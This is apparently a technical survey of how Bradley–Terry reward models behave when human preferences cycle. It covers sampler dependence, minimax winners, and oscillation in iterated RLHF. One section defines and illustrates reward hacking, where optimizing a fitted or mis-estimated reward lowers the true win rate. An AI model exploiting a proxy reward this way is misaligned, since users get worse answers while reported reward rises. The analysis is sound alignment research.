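The preferences are the same in all three rows, but each response gets the highest reward in one of them. The fit nearly reproduces the two common comparisons but gets the rare one badly wrong. In the second row, for instance, the rewards imply that A beats B only about 30% of the time, when the true rate is 80%.

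Win rates against μ explain the pattern. If the sampler gives C ten times as often as it gives A or B, then A and B are compared a tenth as often as each of the other pairs. Most comparisons then involve C, and B does best against C, so the fit ranks B first. In the same way, the fit ranks A first when the sampler mostly gives B, and C first when it mostly gives A. With three responses, any set of pair frequencies corresponds to some μ, provided that every pair comes up sometimes.

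With four or more responses, the pair frequencies may not match independent draws from any μ, and the theorem then no longer applies. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies leaderboards that rank AI models by votes, makes the same point about the Borda count when some pairs are compared more often than others. In such data, a high win rate may also reflect weak opponents. The fit corrects for this if the Bradley–Terry model is true, but when preferences cycle, there is no consistent scale of strength to correct with.

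Some labeling schemes keep the pairs balanced. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of asking labelers to rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields a comparison for every pair. But the model that generated the responses still determines which responses get ranked.

More data from the same sampler would not help. Chen and colleagues prove that the fit is the same for every sampler μ only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If a sampler almost always draws i or j, the fit must match P(i,j) closely, because nearly all informative comparisons involve that pair. A single set of rewards that is the fit for every sampler must therefore match every pair exactly, which means the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Munos and colleagues describe a reward as an implicit comparison with the responses in the training data. A model that takes both responses as input avoids most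 of this dependence on the sampler.

For any preferences with a Condorcet winner, some choice of μ ranks that winner first, but no single μ does so for all such preferences. Chen and colleagues show this for identity preference optimization (IPO), which scores responses directly by their win rate against μ. By the theorem above, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order, so their results about rankings apply to it too.

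One such μ samples the winner nearly all the time. The winner's win rate is then close to one half, and every other response has a lower win rate because it loses to the winner. Choosing this μ requires knowing the winner in advance, at least roughly, though Chen and colleagues think it plausible that good models already produce the better responses more often. The approach fails in a cycle, because sampling one response more often raises the reward of whichever response beats it.

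### A test for whether a reward exists

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for whether any scalar reward can reproduce a set of preferences under Bradley–Terry. It uses the log odds,

ℓ(i,j) = log(P(i,j)/P(j,i)),

which Bradley–Terry requires to equal r(i) − r(j). Going round any closed loop of comparisons, each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the log odds must add up to zero.

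Conversely, if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, a Bradley–Terry model fits the win rates exactly, provided the comparisons connect all the responses and no win rate is 0 or 1. We can set one response's reward to zero and find each other reward by adding up the log odds along a path from that response. Any two paths to the same response form a loop, so they give the same reward.

In the running example the sum is

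log(0.8/0.2) + log(0.7/0.3) + log(0.6/0.4) = log 14 ≈ 2.64.

Every preference cycle fails the test, because all the log odds along it are positive. But preferences can fail without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The ranking is clear, but the log odds around the loop add up to about 0.41. These preferences would pass if A beat C about 69% of the time.

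Xing shows how such data could come from judges who all agree on the true rewards R but notice some differences more easily than others. In this model,

ℓ(i,j) = η(i,j) + β(i,j) [R(i) − R(j)].

The multiplier β(i,j) measures how much attention the judges pay to the difference, and η(i,j) is a tendency to pick one response regardless of merit. A subtle factual error might get a low β even if it matters a lot. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the fit recovers the true rewards up to scale. When β varies across pairs, the sums generally differ from zero.

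Passing the test does not show that the fitted reward is correct. Suppose judges favor polished writing, so polish adds a fixed bonus to a response's log odds in every comparison. The sums are still zero and the fit is perfect, but the reward includes the bonus. A polished answer with a bonus of 1.5 would outrank a plain one whose true reward, scaled by attention, was higher by 1.

### What the fit discards

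When the test fails, the fit returns the closest reward it can. Xing shows that if all the preferences are fairly even, the solution is approximately the one that minimizes

Σ w(i,j) [ℓ(i,j) − (r(i) − r(j))]².

This follows from the first-order condition. Near zero, σ(x) is about 1/2 + x/4, so matching predicted wins to observed wins is almost the same as matching log odds on average. The fit then projects the observed log odds onto the nearest set of log odds that some reward can produce, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The remainder is the cyclic residual, ℓ_cyc, which depends on the sampling as well as the preferences.

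Mathematicians call this split a combinatorial Hodge decomposition. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a related decomposition to build a preference model with a Bradley–Terry part and a separate part for the cyclic preferences that a scalar reward cannot represent.

With three responses and equal sampling, the residual is the loop's sum divided equally among the pairs. In the running example, this is 2.64/3, or about 0.88 per pair. Subtracting it leaves approximate rewards of 0.51 for A, 0 for B and 0.03 for C. The exact rewards were (0.405, 0, 0), so the approximation is rough, and it slightly favors C over B although the exact fit ties them. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns about this gap. The fit works with win probabilities rather than log odds, so even balanced sampling does not guarantee that it recovers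 the transitive part of the log odds.

Xing also calculates how much information the fit loses. The measure is the average KL divergence between the observed outcome probabilities and the ones that the best reward predicts. For small log odds it is about

(1/8) Σ w(i,j) ℓ_cyc(i,j)².

The factor of one eighth arises because two nearly fair coins whose log odds differ by d have a KL divergence of about d²/8. In the running example, the formula gives a loss of 0.097 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per comparison, while the exact loss is 0.085. Xing found the formula accurate to within about 10% on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

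The extra loss from misfit depends on the square of the residual, so a weak cycle adds very little. If each of three responses beats the next 51% of the time, the misfit of the best reward adds only about 0.0002 nats per comparison to a total loss of about 0.69. Developers who looked only at the loss would be unlikely to notice the cycle, even though every response loses to another more often than it wins.

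### A reversal without a preference cycle

In another of Xing's examples, the fit gets the order wrong even though every majority is right. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Judges attend closely to the difference between B and C but much less to the other differences. For a small positive ε, the log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. The log odds around the loop add up to 5ε, so each pair has a residual of 5ε/3 under equal sampling. The fitted rewards are approximately 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C, which puts B above A.

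Xing notes that the reversal also holds in the exact solution at ε = 0.4. People then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. B's large margin over C outweighs its loss to A, so its win rates add up to 1.28 and A's to only 1.20, and B must get the higher reward. The exact rewards are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, which imply that B beats A 53% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result, that the fitted order can disagree with average utility even if the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair.

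Here, too, the outcome depends on the sampling, and A gets the highest reward if the sampler draws C less than about 26% of the time. Chen and colleagues identify a condition that prevents such reversals under every μ. If i ranks above j and j above k, then i must beat k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Xing's example violates this condition because A beats C less often than B does.

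The comparisons alone cannot establish that A is better. Xing proves that if η can take any value, the same data are consistent with any set of true rewards, including one in which B is best and judges tend to choose A anyway. But whichever response is better, the fitted rewards wrongly predict that most people would choose B over A, when 60% prefer A.

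## What maximizing the fitted reward does

When developers compare the three pairs of the running example equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.405 for A and zero for B and C. Suppose they hold this reward fixed and maximize it with a KL penalty, starting from a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales. Since e^0.405 = 1.5, the probability of A is

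π(A) = 1.5^(1/τ) / (1.5^(1/τ) + 2),

and B and C split the rest equally.

| τ | A | B | C | Win rate against the reference | Best counter-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.0% | A, winning 56.7% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 51.0% | A, winning 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 56.3% | C, winning 59.3% |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 56.7% | C, winning 60% |

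B and C are equally likely at every τ because they have the same reward and the same reference probability. The minimax winner makes C three times as likely as B, so no value of τ produces it.

As optimization gets stronger, exploitability first falls and then rises. It starts at 0.067 for the uniform policy, because always answering A beats that policy. Moving toward A reduces this advantage, and exploitability reaches its minimum of 0.033 near τ = 0.29, where A and C do equally well against the policy. As τ falls further, C does better against the policy, and exploitability climbs to 0.1. A moderate penalty helps here, but developers who see only the fitted reward can't tell where to stop.

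### Does any reward lead to the minimax winner?

Swamy and colleagues prove that for some preferences and some reference policy, neither reward-based RLHF nor DPO produces the minimax winner. Their proof sketch uses three responses, a uniform reference policy and preferences whose minimax winner is (x, x, 1 − 2x), with x between 1/3 and 1/2. Either one response has the highest reward, two tie for it, or all three do. Maximizing the reward then gives (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) respectively, up to the order of the responses, and none of these is the minimax winner.

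The sketch gives these outcomes only for the limit as τ approaches zero. With a penalty (τ > 0), a reward that ties the first two responses and puts them τ log(x/(1 − 2x)) above the third gives exactly (x, x, 1 − 2x). Whether training can reach the minimax winner then depends on which reward the fit returns.

In the full proof, Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch ignores regularization and turn to a specific case. A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so the minimax winner is (5/12, 5/12, 1/6). They take the reward to be 1 for B and 0 for the others. The optimized policy then chooses A and C equally often at every positive τ, unlike the minimax winner.

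But the Bradley–Terry fit gives A and C different rewards. Each response's win rates against the other two add up to 0.7 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.0 for C, so with equal sampling the fitted rewards are about −0.42 for A, 0.42 for B and 0 for C. The theorem still holds, but for a different reason. This reward makes B more likely than A at every τ, while the minimax winner gives them equal probability.

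The full proof for DPO compares losses. To produce the minimax winner, DPO's implied rewards would have to be equal for A and B and lower for C. That gap reduces the loss on B versus C, where B is preferred, but it raises the loss on C versus A, where C is preferred, by a larger amount. The uniform reference policy, which implies no gaps, therefore always has a lower loss.

The same failure occurs in every three-response cycle except the symmetric one if the reference is uniform and the sampling is equal. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and let w be the minimax winner's weights.

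1. By the margin rule, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A are proportional to w(C), w(A) and w(B).
2. Adding up each response's margins shows that the fit gives A a higher reward than B exactly when w(C) is above 1/3. In the same way, it gives B a higher reward than C exactly when w(A) is above 1/3.
3. Let A be the response with the largest weight, which is above 1/3 unless all three are equal. The fit then puts B above C, so the policy can match w only if w(B) is above w(C).
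4. That makes w(C) the smallest weight, and therefore below 1/3, so the fit also puts B above A. The policy gives B more often than A, although A has the largest weight.

Unequal sampling can make the optimized policy exactly match the minimax winner. In the running example at τ = 0.5, this happens if nearly three quarters of the comparisons are between C and A, 17% are between A and B, and 11% are between B and C. However, choosing these frequencies requires already knowing the preferences.

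Swamy and colleagues also ran an experiment with three options. They mixed three populations in various proportions so that the combined preferences cycled. The policy trained on a reward model always converged to a single option, even though the researchers kept updating the reward model during training.

### Label noise as a tie-breaker

In the symmetric cycle, the exact fit gives all three responses the same reward. Maximizing a constant reward leaves the policy at the reference for any τ, and a uniform reference is already the minimax winner. So reward maximization does no harm here with unlimited data. With finitely many labels, though, the three rewards will almost never be exactly equal.

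If each response beats the next 70% of the time and developers collect 100 labels per pair, the standard error of each observed win rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.046. When the rewards are close to zero, each one is about 4/3 × (the sum of the response's two win rates − 1). The A–B win rate therefore enters the gap between A and B twice, and the other two win rates enter it once each. The gap's variance is (4/3)² × (2² + 1² + 1²) times that of a single win rate, so its standard error is about 0.15.

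At τ = 1, a reward gap of 0.15 changes the odds between two responses to only 1.16 to 1. At τ = 0.05, it changes them to about 20 to 1. The top response usually leads the runner-up by less, about 0.09 on average, but at τ = 0.05 even that lead gives odds of 6 to 1. The policy then mostly gives one response, even though another response beats it nearly 70% of the time. Fitting the reward to a new sample of labels from the same population could give a different response the highest reward.

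More labels help only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. If τ is halved, keeping the odds the same requires four times as many labels. With 10,000 labels per pair and τ = 0.05, a gap of one standard error gives odds of about 1.35 to 1.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates these two problems formally. It splits the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible into a part due to the wrong preference model, a part due to the variance of the estimates, and a smaller remainder. More data reduces the variance but not the misfit. The analysis assumes a true reward for scoring the policy, but the distinction also applies to exploitability. With a uniform reference, all the harm in the symmetric cycle comes from variance, while in the running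 example the policy still loses to C even with unlimited data.

Their method first trains a separate model to compare responses directly, then uses that model's predicted labels on extra response pairs from the reference policy to reduce the variance of the reward fit. The target reward is unchanged, so the method addresses noise but not cycles.

### What reward hacking means without a true reward

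Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hacking in terms of two scalar rewards, a true one and a proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the policy's expected rewards. For example, suppose a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. The proxy favors cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner prefers the reverse.

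Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every randomized policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. With finitely many policies, other unhackable pairs exist, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this result needs an extra condition to exclude some degenerate sets of policies.

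When people's preferences cycle, no true reward can represent them. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) propose judging a policy by its win rate against a chosen opponent. They require that the score for one response against another increase with the probability that people prefer the first, and that the evaluation weight responses, opponents and prompts by how often they occur. They prove that only win rates against a chosen opponent meet these requirements, up to an increasing transformation of each preference probability. This win rate can be identified from data without assuming the Bradley–Terry model (*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, 2026).

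Win rates against a fixed opponent μ define a scalar reward, in which response i scores P(i ≻ μ). Skalse and colleagues' definition can therefore be applied to it, but even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit can then count as hackable. Suppose the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with rewards of 4, 1 and 0 for X, Y and Z. Their win rates against a uniform μ are about 81%, 43% and 26%. A policy that gives X 27% of the time and Z otherwise has an average reward of 1.08 and a win rate of 41%. Always answering Y has a lower reward, 1, but a higher win rate, 43%. The two measures disagree because increasing a response's reward keeps raising the average reward even after the response's win rate has almost reached its maximum.

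*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls Skalse and colleagues' condition too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally states a version in which hacking occurs when the policy optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. If the true reward is the win rate against the reference policy, the threshold is one half. This test is more useful here than checking whether the proxy ranks any two policies in the wrong order, because it evaluates the policy that optimization produces.

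The answer still depends on the opponent. Under Bradley–Terry, Zhang and Ranganath prove, a single optimal policy maximizes the win rate against every opponent. A cycle breaks this. In the running example, reward maximization moves the policy from uniform to always answering A, and its win rates change as follows:

| Opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference | 50% | 57% |
| Always A | 43% | 50% |
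| Always B | 53% | 80% |
| Always C | 53% | 40% |

The optimized policy does better against three of these opponents and worse against the fourth. Whether the fitted reward has led the optimizer to a worse policy depends on whether users would otherwise have received C.

A policy can also be judged by average utility, since each person may have a scalar utility even when majority preferences cycle. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If people pick a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 only 1% of the time, and there is no KL limit, the paper's bounds guarantee a distortion of at most about 5.5 for reward maximization and about 2.3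 for the minimax winner.

### The win rate against μ cannot fall

Reward maximization is safe in the ideal case, even when preferences cycle, if safety is judged by win rate against the sampling distribution μ. In the ideal case, each response has its own free reward parameter, the data are unlimited, and both responses in every comparison are drawn independently from μ, which is also the reference policy.

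Write u(i) for response i's win rate against μ, and s for 1/τ, so that a larger s means harder optimization. The optimized policy is

π(i) = μ(i) exp(s r(i)) / Z.

Differentiating with respect to s gives dπ(i)/ds = π(i)[r(i) − r̄], where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The policy's win rate against μ is Σᵢ π(i)u(i), so it changes at the rate

Σᵢ π(i)u(i)[r(i) − r̄],

which is the covariance of u and r under the policy. The same covariance can also be written as a sum over pairs:

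½ Σᵢ Σⱼ π(i)π(j)[u(i) − u(j)][r(i) − r(j)].

The fitted rewards have the same order as the responses' win rates against μ, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and the sum cannot be negative. The policy's win rate against μ starts at one half, when the policy equals μ. As τ decreases, it strictly rises unless all the responses have the same win rate, in which case it stays constant. As τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest Borda score, or is shared if several tie, as Gölz and colleagues note.

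So in this setting, training on the fitted reward can't make the policy worse than the starting model in a direct comparison. The same holds for DPO's exact solution.

The argument uses only the order of the rewards, not their sizes. The result about the win rate against μ holds even if the reference policy differs from μ, but it describes the model that developers started with only if the two match.

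### When the sampler and the reference policy differ

Developers often reuse comparisons of responses from older or different models. Suppose the reference policy is uniform but the sampler gives C ten times as often as A or B. As in the previous section, the fit then ranks B first, so hard optimization produces a policy that always answers B.

The policy's win rate rises from 52.5% to 64% against the sampler but falls from 50% to 47% against the reference policy. The fitted reward has risen even though people prefer the reference policy, so this is reward hacking by the threshold definition, with win rate as the true reward. Stopping early doesn't help, because the win rate against the reference policy is already down to about 49% at τ = 1.

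Gölz and colleagues show that such a mismatch can reduce average utility far more, even without a cycle. In their construction, most people like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority likes only b. The sampler almost always gives c. Both a and b usually lose to c, but the minority makes b lose slightly less often, so the fit gives b a higher reward than a. The reference policy almost never gives c, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that, so the policy can choose only between a and b. It chooses b, even though a's average utility is higher by a factor that grows exponentially with the parameter for how sharply people choose. With these numbers, always answering b would win only about 38% of comparisons with the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss of utility can be when the sampler matches the reference policy.

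### Pairs that are not drawn independently

Matching the overall frequency of each response is not enough if some pairs rarely meet. Take four responses, with a reference policy that gives each a quarter of the time. Developers compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A equally often, and almost never compare A with C or B with D. Every response appears in the same number of comparisons. Suppose the preferences are:

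- A beats B and D 60% of the time.
- B and D each beat C 55% of the time.
- C beats A 90% of the time.
- B and D tie.

The Bradley–Terry model fits the four common comparisons exactly, with rewards of 0.41 for A, 0 for B and D, and −0.20 for C. A policy optimized hard against these rewards therefore always answers A, which wins only 45% of comparisons with the reference policy. Always answering C would win 57.5%, but C has the lowest reward. The good fit is misleading because the data contain almost no evidence of the cycle from A to B to C and back to A.

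Gölz and colleagues prove that with correlated pairs, the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound, regardless of how noisy people's choices are. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### Rewards for responses nobody rated

A neural network only estimates the rewards of most responses, and its errors can rank the responses in the wrong order. The win rate against μ still changes at a rate equal to the covariance of u with the reward, but these errors can make the covariance negative, in which case the win rate falls.

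Suppose the reference policy in the running example also produces a fourth response, D, one time in a thousand. D loses to each of the other three responses 80% of the time, but no rater has seen it, and the network wrongly gives it a reward of 1.

| τ | Probability of D | Average fitted reward | True win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.35 | 53% |
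| 0.1 | 53% | 0.71 | 37% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 1 | 20% |

The true win rate rises at first because the optimizer mostly shifts probability from B and C to A. It collapses once the exponential weight on D's reward is large enough to offset D's small starting probability. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier reinforcement learning experiments, where the true reward first rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

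The cycle among A, B and C does not cause this collapse, which would also happen if preferences among them were transitive. A fall in true win rate during training is therefore not evidence that preferences cycle.

### Few labels and imperfect optimization

Sampling noise can also reverse the order of the rewards. In the running example with 100 labels per pair, A's lead of 0.405 is more than two and a half times its standard error, so the fit will nearly always rank A first. With ten labels per pair, the lead is smaller than one standard error, and B or C will often rank first. Either would win only 47% of the time against the uniform reference policy.

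The guarantee also holds for the exact optimum at each τ, which training may not reach. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets, using a learned judge both to relabel the data and to measure win rates against the starting model. On one dataset, the win rate of standard RLHF was 55% at τ = 1, 69% at τ = 0.1, 64% at τ = 0.01 and 70% at τ = 0.001. Replacing the learned reward with the judge's own preferences did not improve the results overall. How well each run minimized its training loss predicted its win rate better than τ did, so Zhang and Ranganath attribute the uneven results mainly to optimization difficulties.

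## Retraining on the policy's own responses

Developers often train in several rounds. In each round, they sample responses from the current model, collect labels on them, refit the reward model and optimize again, so the sampling distribution μ changes every round. Because the fitted reward ranks responses by their win rate against responses drawn from μ, the ranking can change too, even if people's preferences stay the same.

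### Three rounds back to the start

Suppose the policy in the running example almost always gives A. C does best against A, so the fitted reward model ranks C first, and hard optimization produces a policy that almost always gives C. The next round leads to B in the same way, and the round after that leads back to A.

When nearly all the samples are the same response, the reward of any other response relative to it is the log odds that the other response beats it. The table shows these rewards and the policy they produce with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1.

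| Sampler mostly gives | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.39 | 0.41 | C, 98.3% |
| C | −0.41 | 0.85 | 0 | B, 99.98% |
| B | 1.39 | 0 | −0.85 | A, 99.9999% |

The sequence repeats every three rounds. Each new model beats the one before it, by about 60%, 70% and 80%. Developers who tested each model only against its predecessor would record three improvements but end up back at the model they started with. A test against the model from three rounds earlier would show a tie.

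Averaging the policies doesn't help much here. Over a full cycle, the average policy is close to an equal mix of the three responses, and A beats that mix 57% of the time. The average policy is therefore not the minimax winner.

### When the loop settles and when it oscillates

Chen and colleagues work out how this depends on the training settings. They study IPO, the method that scores responses by win rate. Each round applies the update

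π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α π_ref(i)^(1−α) exp(β u_t(i)),

where u_t(i) is response i's win rate against the sampling distribution μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀. Three settings control the loop:

- α is how far the reference policy follows the current one. At α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at α = 1 it is always the previous round's policy.
- λ is the share of samples that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed distribution π₀.
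- β is the strength of each step, equal to 1/τ.

Suppose π_ref and π₀ are uniform in the symmetric cycle with margin a. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, because every response wins against it half the time. To check whether the loop returns to this policy after a small disturbance, we can write π_t(i) = 1/3 + d(i), where the three deviations d(i) sum to zero.

1. Near the uniform policy, log π_t(i) is about log(1/3) + 3d(i), so the reference adds 3αd(i) to the exponent.
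2. A gains when the sample contains more of B and loses when it contains more of C. Its win rate therefore changes by λa[d(B) − d(C)], which adds β times that amount to the exponent.
3. Converting exponents back into probabilities multiplies small changes by 1/3.

The new deviation of A is therefore

d′(A) = αd(A) + (βλa/3)[d(B) − d(C)],

and the formulas for B and C follow the same pattern around the cycle.

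Because the three deviations add up to zero, they describe a point in a plane. Replacing d(A) with d(B) − d(C), and the other two in the same way, turns that point by 90 degrees around the center and moves it √3 times as far out. The new deviation is thus α times the old one plus a perpendicular component, βλa/√3 times as long as the old one. By Pythagoras, the distance from the center changes each round by a factor of

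√(α² + a²β²λ²/3).

The step has eigenvalues α ± iβλa/√3, with absolute value √(α² + a²β²λ²/3). If this is above 1, small deviations grow and the policy spirals away from uniform.

If α is below 1, the policy can settle only where all three responses are equally likely. At any other fixed point, responses with higher win rates would have higher probabilities, so the average win rate weighted by the policy would exceed the plain average. But both averages are one half in the symmetric cycle. Chen and colleagues also show that the ratios between the probabilities stay bounded when α is below 1, so the policy cannot converge to a single response.

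Suppose each response beats the next 70% of the time, so a = 0.2. The table gives the step strength above which the loop oscillates.

| α | λ | Oscillates for β above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | any positive share | 0 |

With α = 0.9, λ = 1 and β = 4, which is just past the threshold, a small deviation rotates by about 27 degrees and grows by 1.2% each round, so the policy takes about 13 rounds to complete one cycle.

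Refreshing the reference has the destabilizing effect shown in this table, but it also strengthens optimization in the long run, because each round builds on the last. When λ = 1, a fixed point of the update satisfies the same equation as the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty on both players, with τ = (1 − α)/β. At the thresholds above, this long-run τ is about 0.12 for α = 0 and about 0.03 for α = 0.9. So for the same final strength of optimization, many small steps from a refreshed reference are more stable than large steps from a fixed one.

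### The gap between the two theorems

Chen and colleagues also prove that the loop converges from any starting policy, whatever the preferences, if

α + (βλ/2) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1.

The norm ‖P − 1/2‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of margins can stretch a vector. It equals √3·a in the symmetric cycle. With a = 0.2, λ = 1 and α = 0.9, convergence is guaranteed for β below about 0.58, while the instability condition requires β above about 3.8. Neither theorem covers the values in between.

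The convergence proof is conservative in two ways. It bounds how strongly the exponents can affect the probabilities by 1/2, the worst case over all policies, although the factor at the uniform policy is 1/3. Using 1/3 would raise the limit only from 0.58 to 0.87. Most of the gap between 0.58 and the threshold of 3.8 at the uniform policy arises because the proof adds the lengths of the step's two components, as if they pointed in the same direction. The threshold is as high as 3.8 because the components are perpendicular at the uniform policy, but they need not be elsewhere, and the proof has to cover every policy. For β between 0.58 and 3.8, a policy that starts close to uniform will return to it, but the theorems don't establish whether one that starts far away could keep circling.

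The guarantee also weakens as the number of responses grows. With 100 responses and no other information about the preferences, the guarantee requires βλ to be below about 0.04, even with a fixed reference. When λ = 1, this means τ must be above 25, which allows hardly any optimization.

### Loops that refit a reward

The loop becomes unstable sooner if each round fits a Bradley–Terry reward or uses DPO. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so near the uniform policy the fit turns a small gap in win rates into a reward gap four times as large. The same steps as before then give oscillation when

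α² + 16a²β²λ²/3 ≥ 1.

With a = 0.2 and λ = 1, the threshold for β falls to about 0.94 at α = 0.9 and to about 2.2 at α = 0, which corresponds to τ = 0.46. These figures assume that every round reaches its exact optimum. Training that stops before the optimum takes smaller steps, so a real pipeline may stay stable at a smaller τ.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the same loop using the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. A reward model is stable if optimizing against it, collecting new data and refitting gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model at a steady rate if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the policy's responses do not change too sharply with the reward, but hard optimization makes them change very sharply.

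Rewards that are stable in this sense may not recover from a small disturbance. In the symmetric cycle, equal rewards for all three responses are stable at every τ, because they lead to a uniform policy and a uniform sample gives equal rewards again. But when a = 0.2, the reference is fixed, and all samples come from the current policy, a small disturbance grows if τ is below 0.46.

### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

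Chen and colleagues tested whether less regular cycles behave the same way, using preference matrices built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and applied the logistic function to the difference in the responses' scores on it, so a one-point lead became a 73% chance of being preferred.

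Of the 7,497 resulting matrices, 118 (1.6%) contained a cycle and 4,924 were strongly transitive, which keeps the fitted ranking correct under every μ. The researchers set the rest aside. The cycles arise because different attributes decide different pairs, as with Tversky's employer. But the researchers assigned the attributes at random, so the 1.6% rate does not measure how often people's preferences cycle.

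They applied the update 3,000 times to each matrix, starting from the uniform policy. This was a simulation of the formula, in which a policy is just four probabilities, and they trained no language model. On one of the cyclic matrices the policy converged at the mildest setting. It kept oscillating when they raised α to 0.9, and also when they kept α at 0.45 and raised βλ to 8. (The paper gives βλ as 0.4 for the run with α = 0.9. Small deviations would shrink at that setting, so 4.0 was probably intended.)

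Across all 118 cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillations grew with α and βλ, though sizes varied a lot between matrices. In the DPO version, the average grew with β and λ but hardly changed with α.

Oscillation still occurred when the labels were noisy. Chen and colleagues replaced each probability in an example matrix with the result of five simulated comparisons and saw the same kinds of behavior. However, they drew this noise once and kept it for the whole run, whereas real retraining uses new labels, with new noise, in every round.

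### Collapse when the ranking is clear

If preferences are strongly transitive, the loop does not rotate but can concentrate on the top response. Two responses are enough to show how. Suppose people prefer X to Y 60% of the time. Whatever the mix in the sample, X's win rate is then 0.1 higher than Y's. With a uniform reference, the log odds of X over Y therefore follow

r_{t+1} = αr_t + 0.1β.

At β = 4 and α = 0, the log odds settle at 0.4 and the policy gives X 60% of the time. At α = 0.9, they settle at 4 and the policy gives X 98% of the time. At α = 1, they grow by 0.4 every round without limit.

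Chen and colleagues prove the general version, in which the policy converges to the top response when α = 1. When α is below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the share left for the lower-ranked ones shrinks as βλ/(1 − α) grows. In their simulations, sampling more from the current policy by raising λ left the final policies slightly less concentrated, although one would expect the opposite from this ratio.

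The collapse is a success in terms of exploitability, because the top response is the Condorcet winner, but it makes responses less diverse. In the example, 40% of people prefer Y and would almost never see it.

### A refitted reward model that did not rotate

The equations predict that the policy will rotate among the options when preferences cycle and the policy is optimized hard. Yet in the three-option experiment described earlier, Swamy and colleagues found that the policy settled on a single option, even though they updated the reward model after every 16 policy updates. Each of the three populations in the experiment cared about only one of the three pairs of options. They trained the policy for 50 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

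The reported result is the policy's average choice over the whole run. An average near one option means the policy stayed near that option for most of the run, because a policy that kept rotating among the options would have an average well away from any single one.

If the reward always equaled the win rate against the current policy, and the policy moved in small steps, the average policy over training would approach the minimax winner. Swamy and colleagues suggest that updating the reward model often enough on fresh samples might come close to this. In practice, however, more frequent updates made training unstable. Less frequent updates, combined with a smaller bonus for randomness, made the policy converge early to an arbitrary option.

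One plausible explanation is that a nearly deterministic policy stops producing informative comparisons. Comparing A with A provides no evidence about rewards, because r(A) − r(A) is zero whatever r(A) is. Suppose a policy gives A 99% of the time and the other two options 0.5% each. If both responses in a pair come from this policy, only about 2% of pairs contain two different options. A batch of 64 comparisons, the size used in the experiment, would contain about one such pair. The reward model then gets almost no evidence that C beats A, so it keeps assigning A the high reward it learned earlier.

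Chen and colleagues' equations leave this out because they assume unlimited data, in which even the rarest response affects the fit. In the period-three example, the policy that mostly gives C gives B only about once in 60 million responses, but the next fit still ranks B first. If developers sampled 10,000 pairs instead, the chance that B appeared would be about 1 in 3,000. Without B, the labels would compare only C and A, so C would keep the higher reward and the policy would stay at C, even though people would still prefer B to C 70% of the time.

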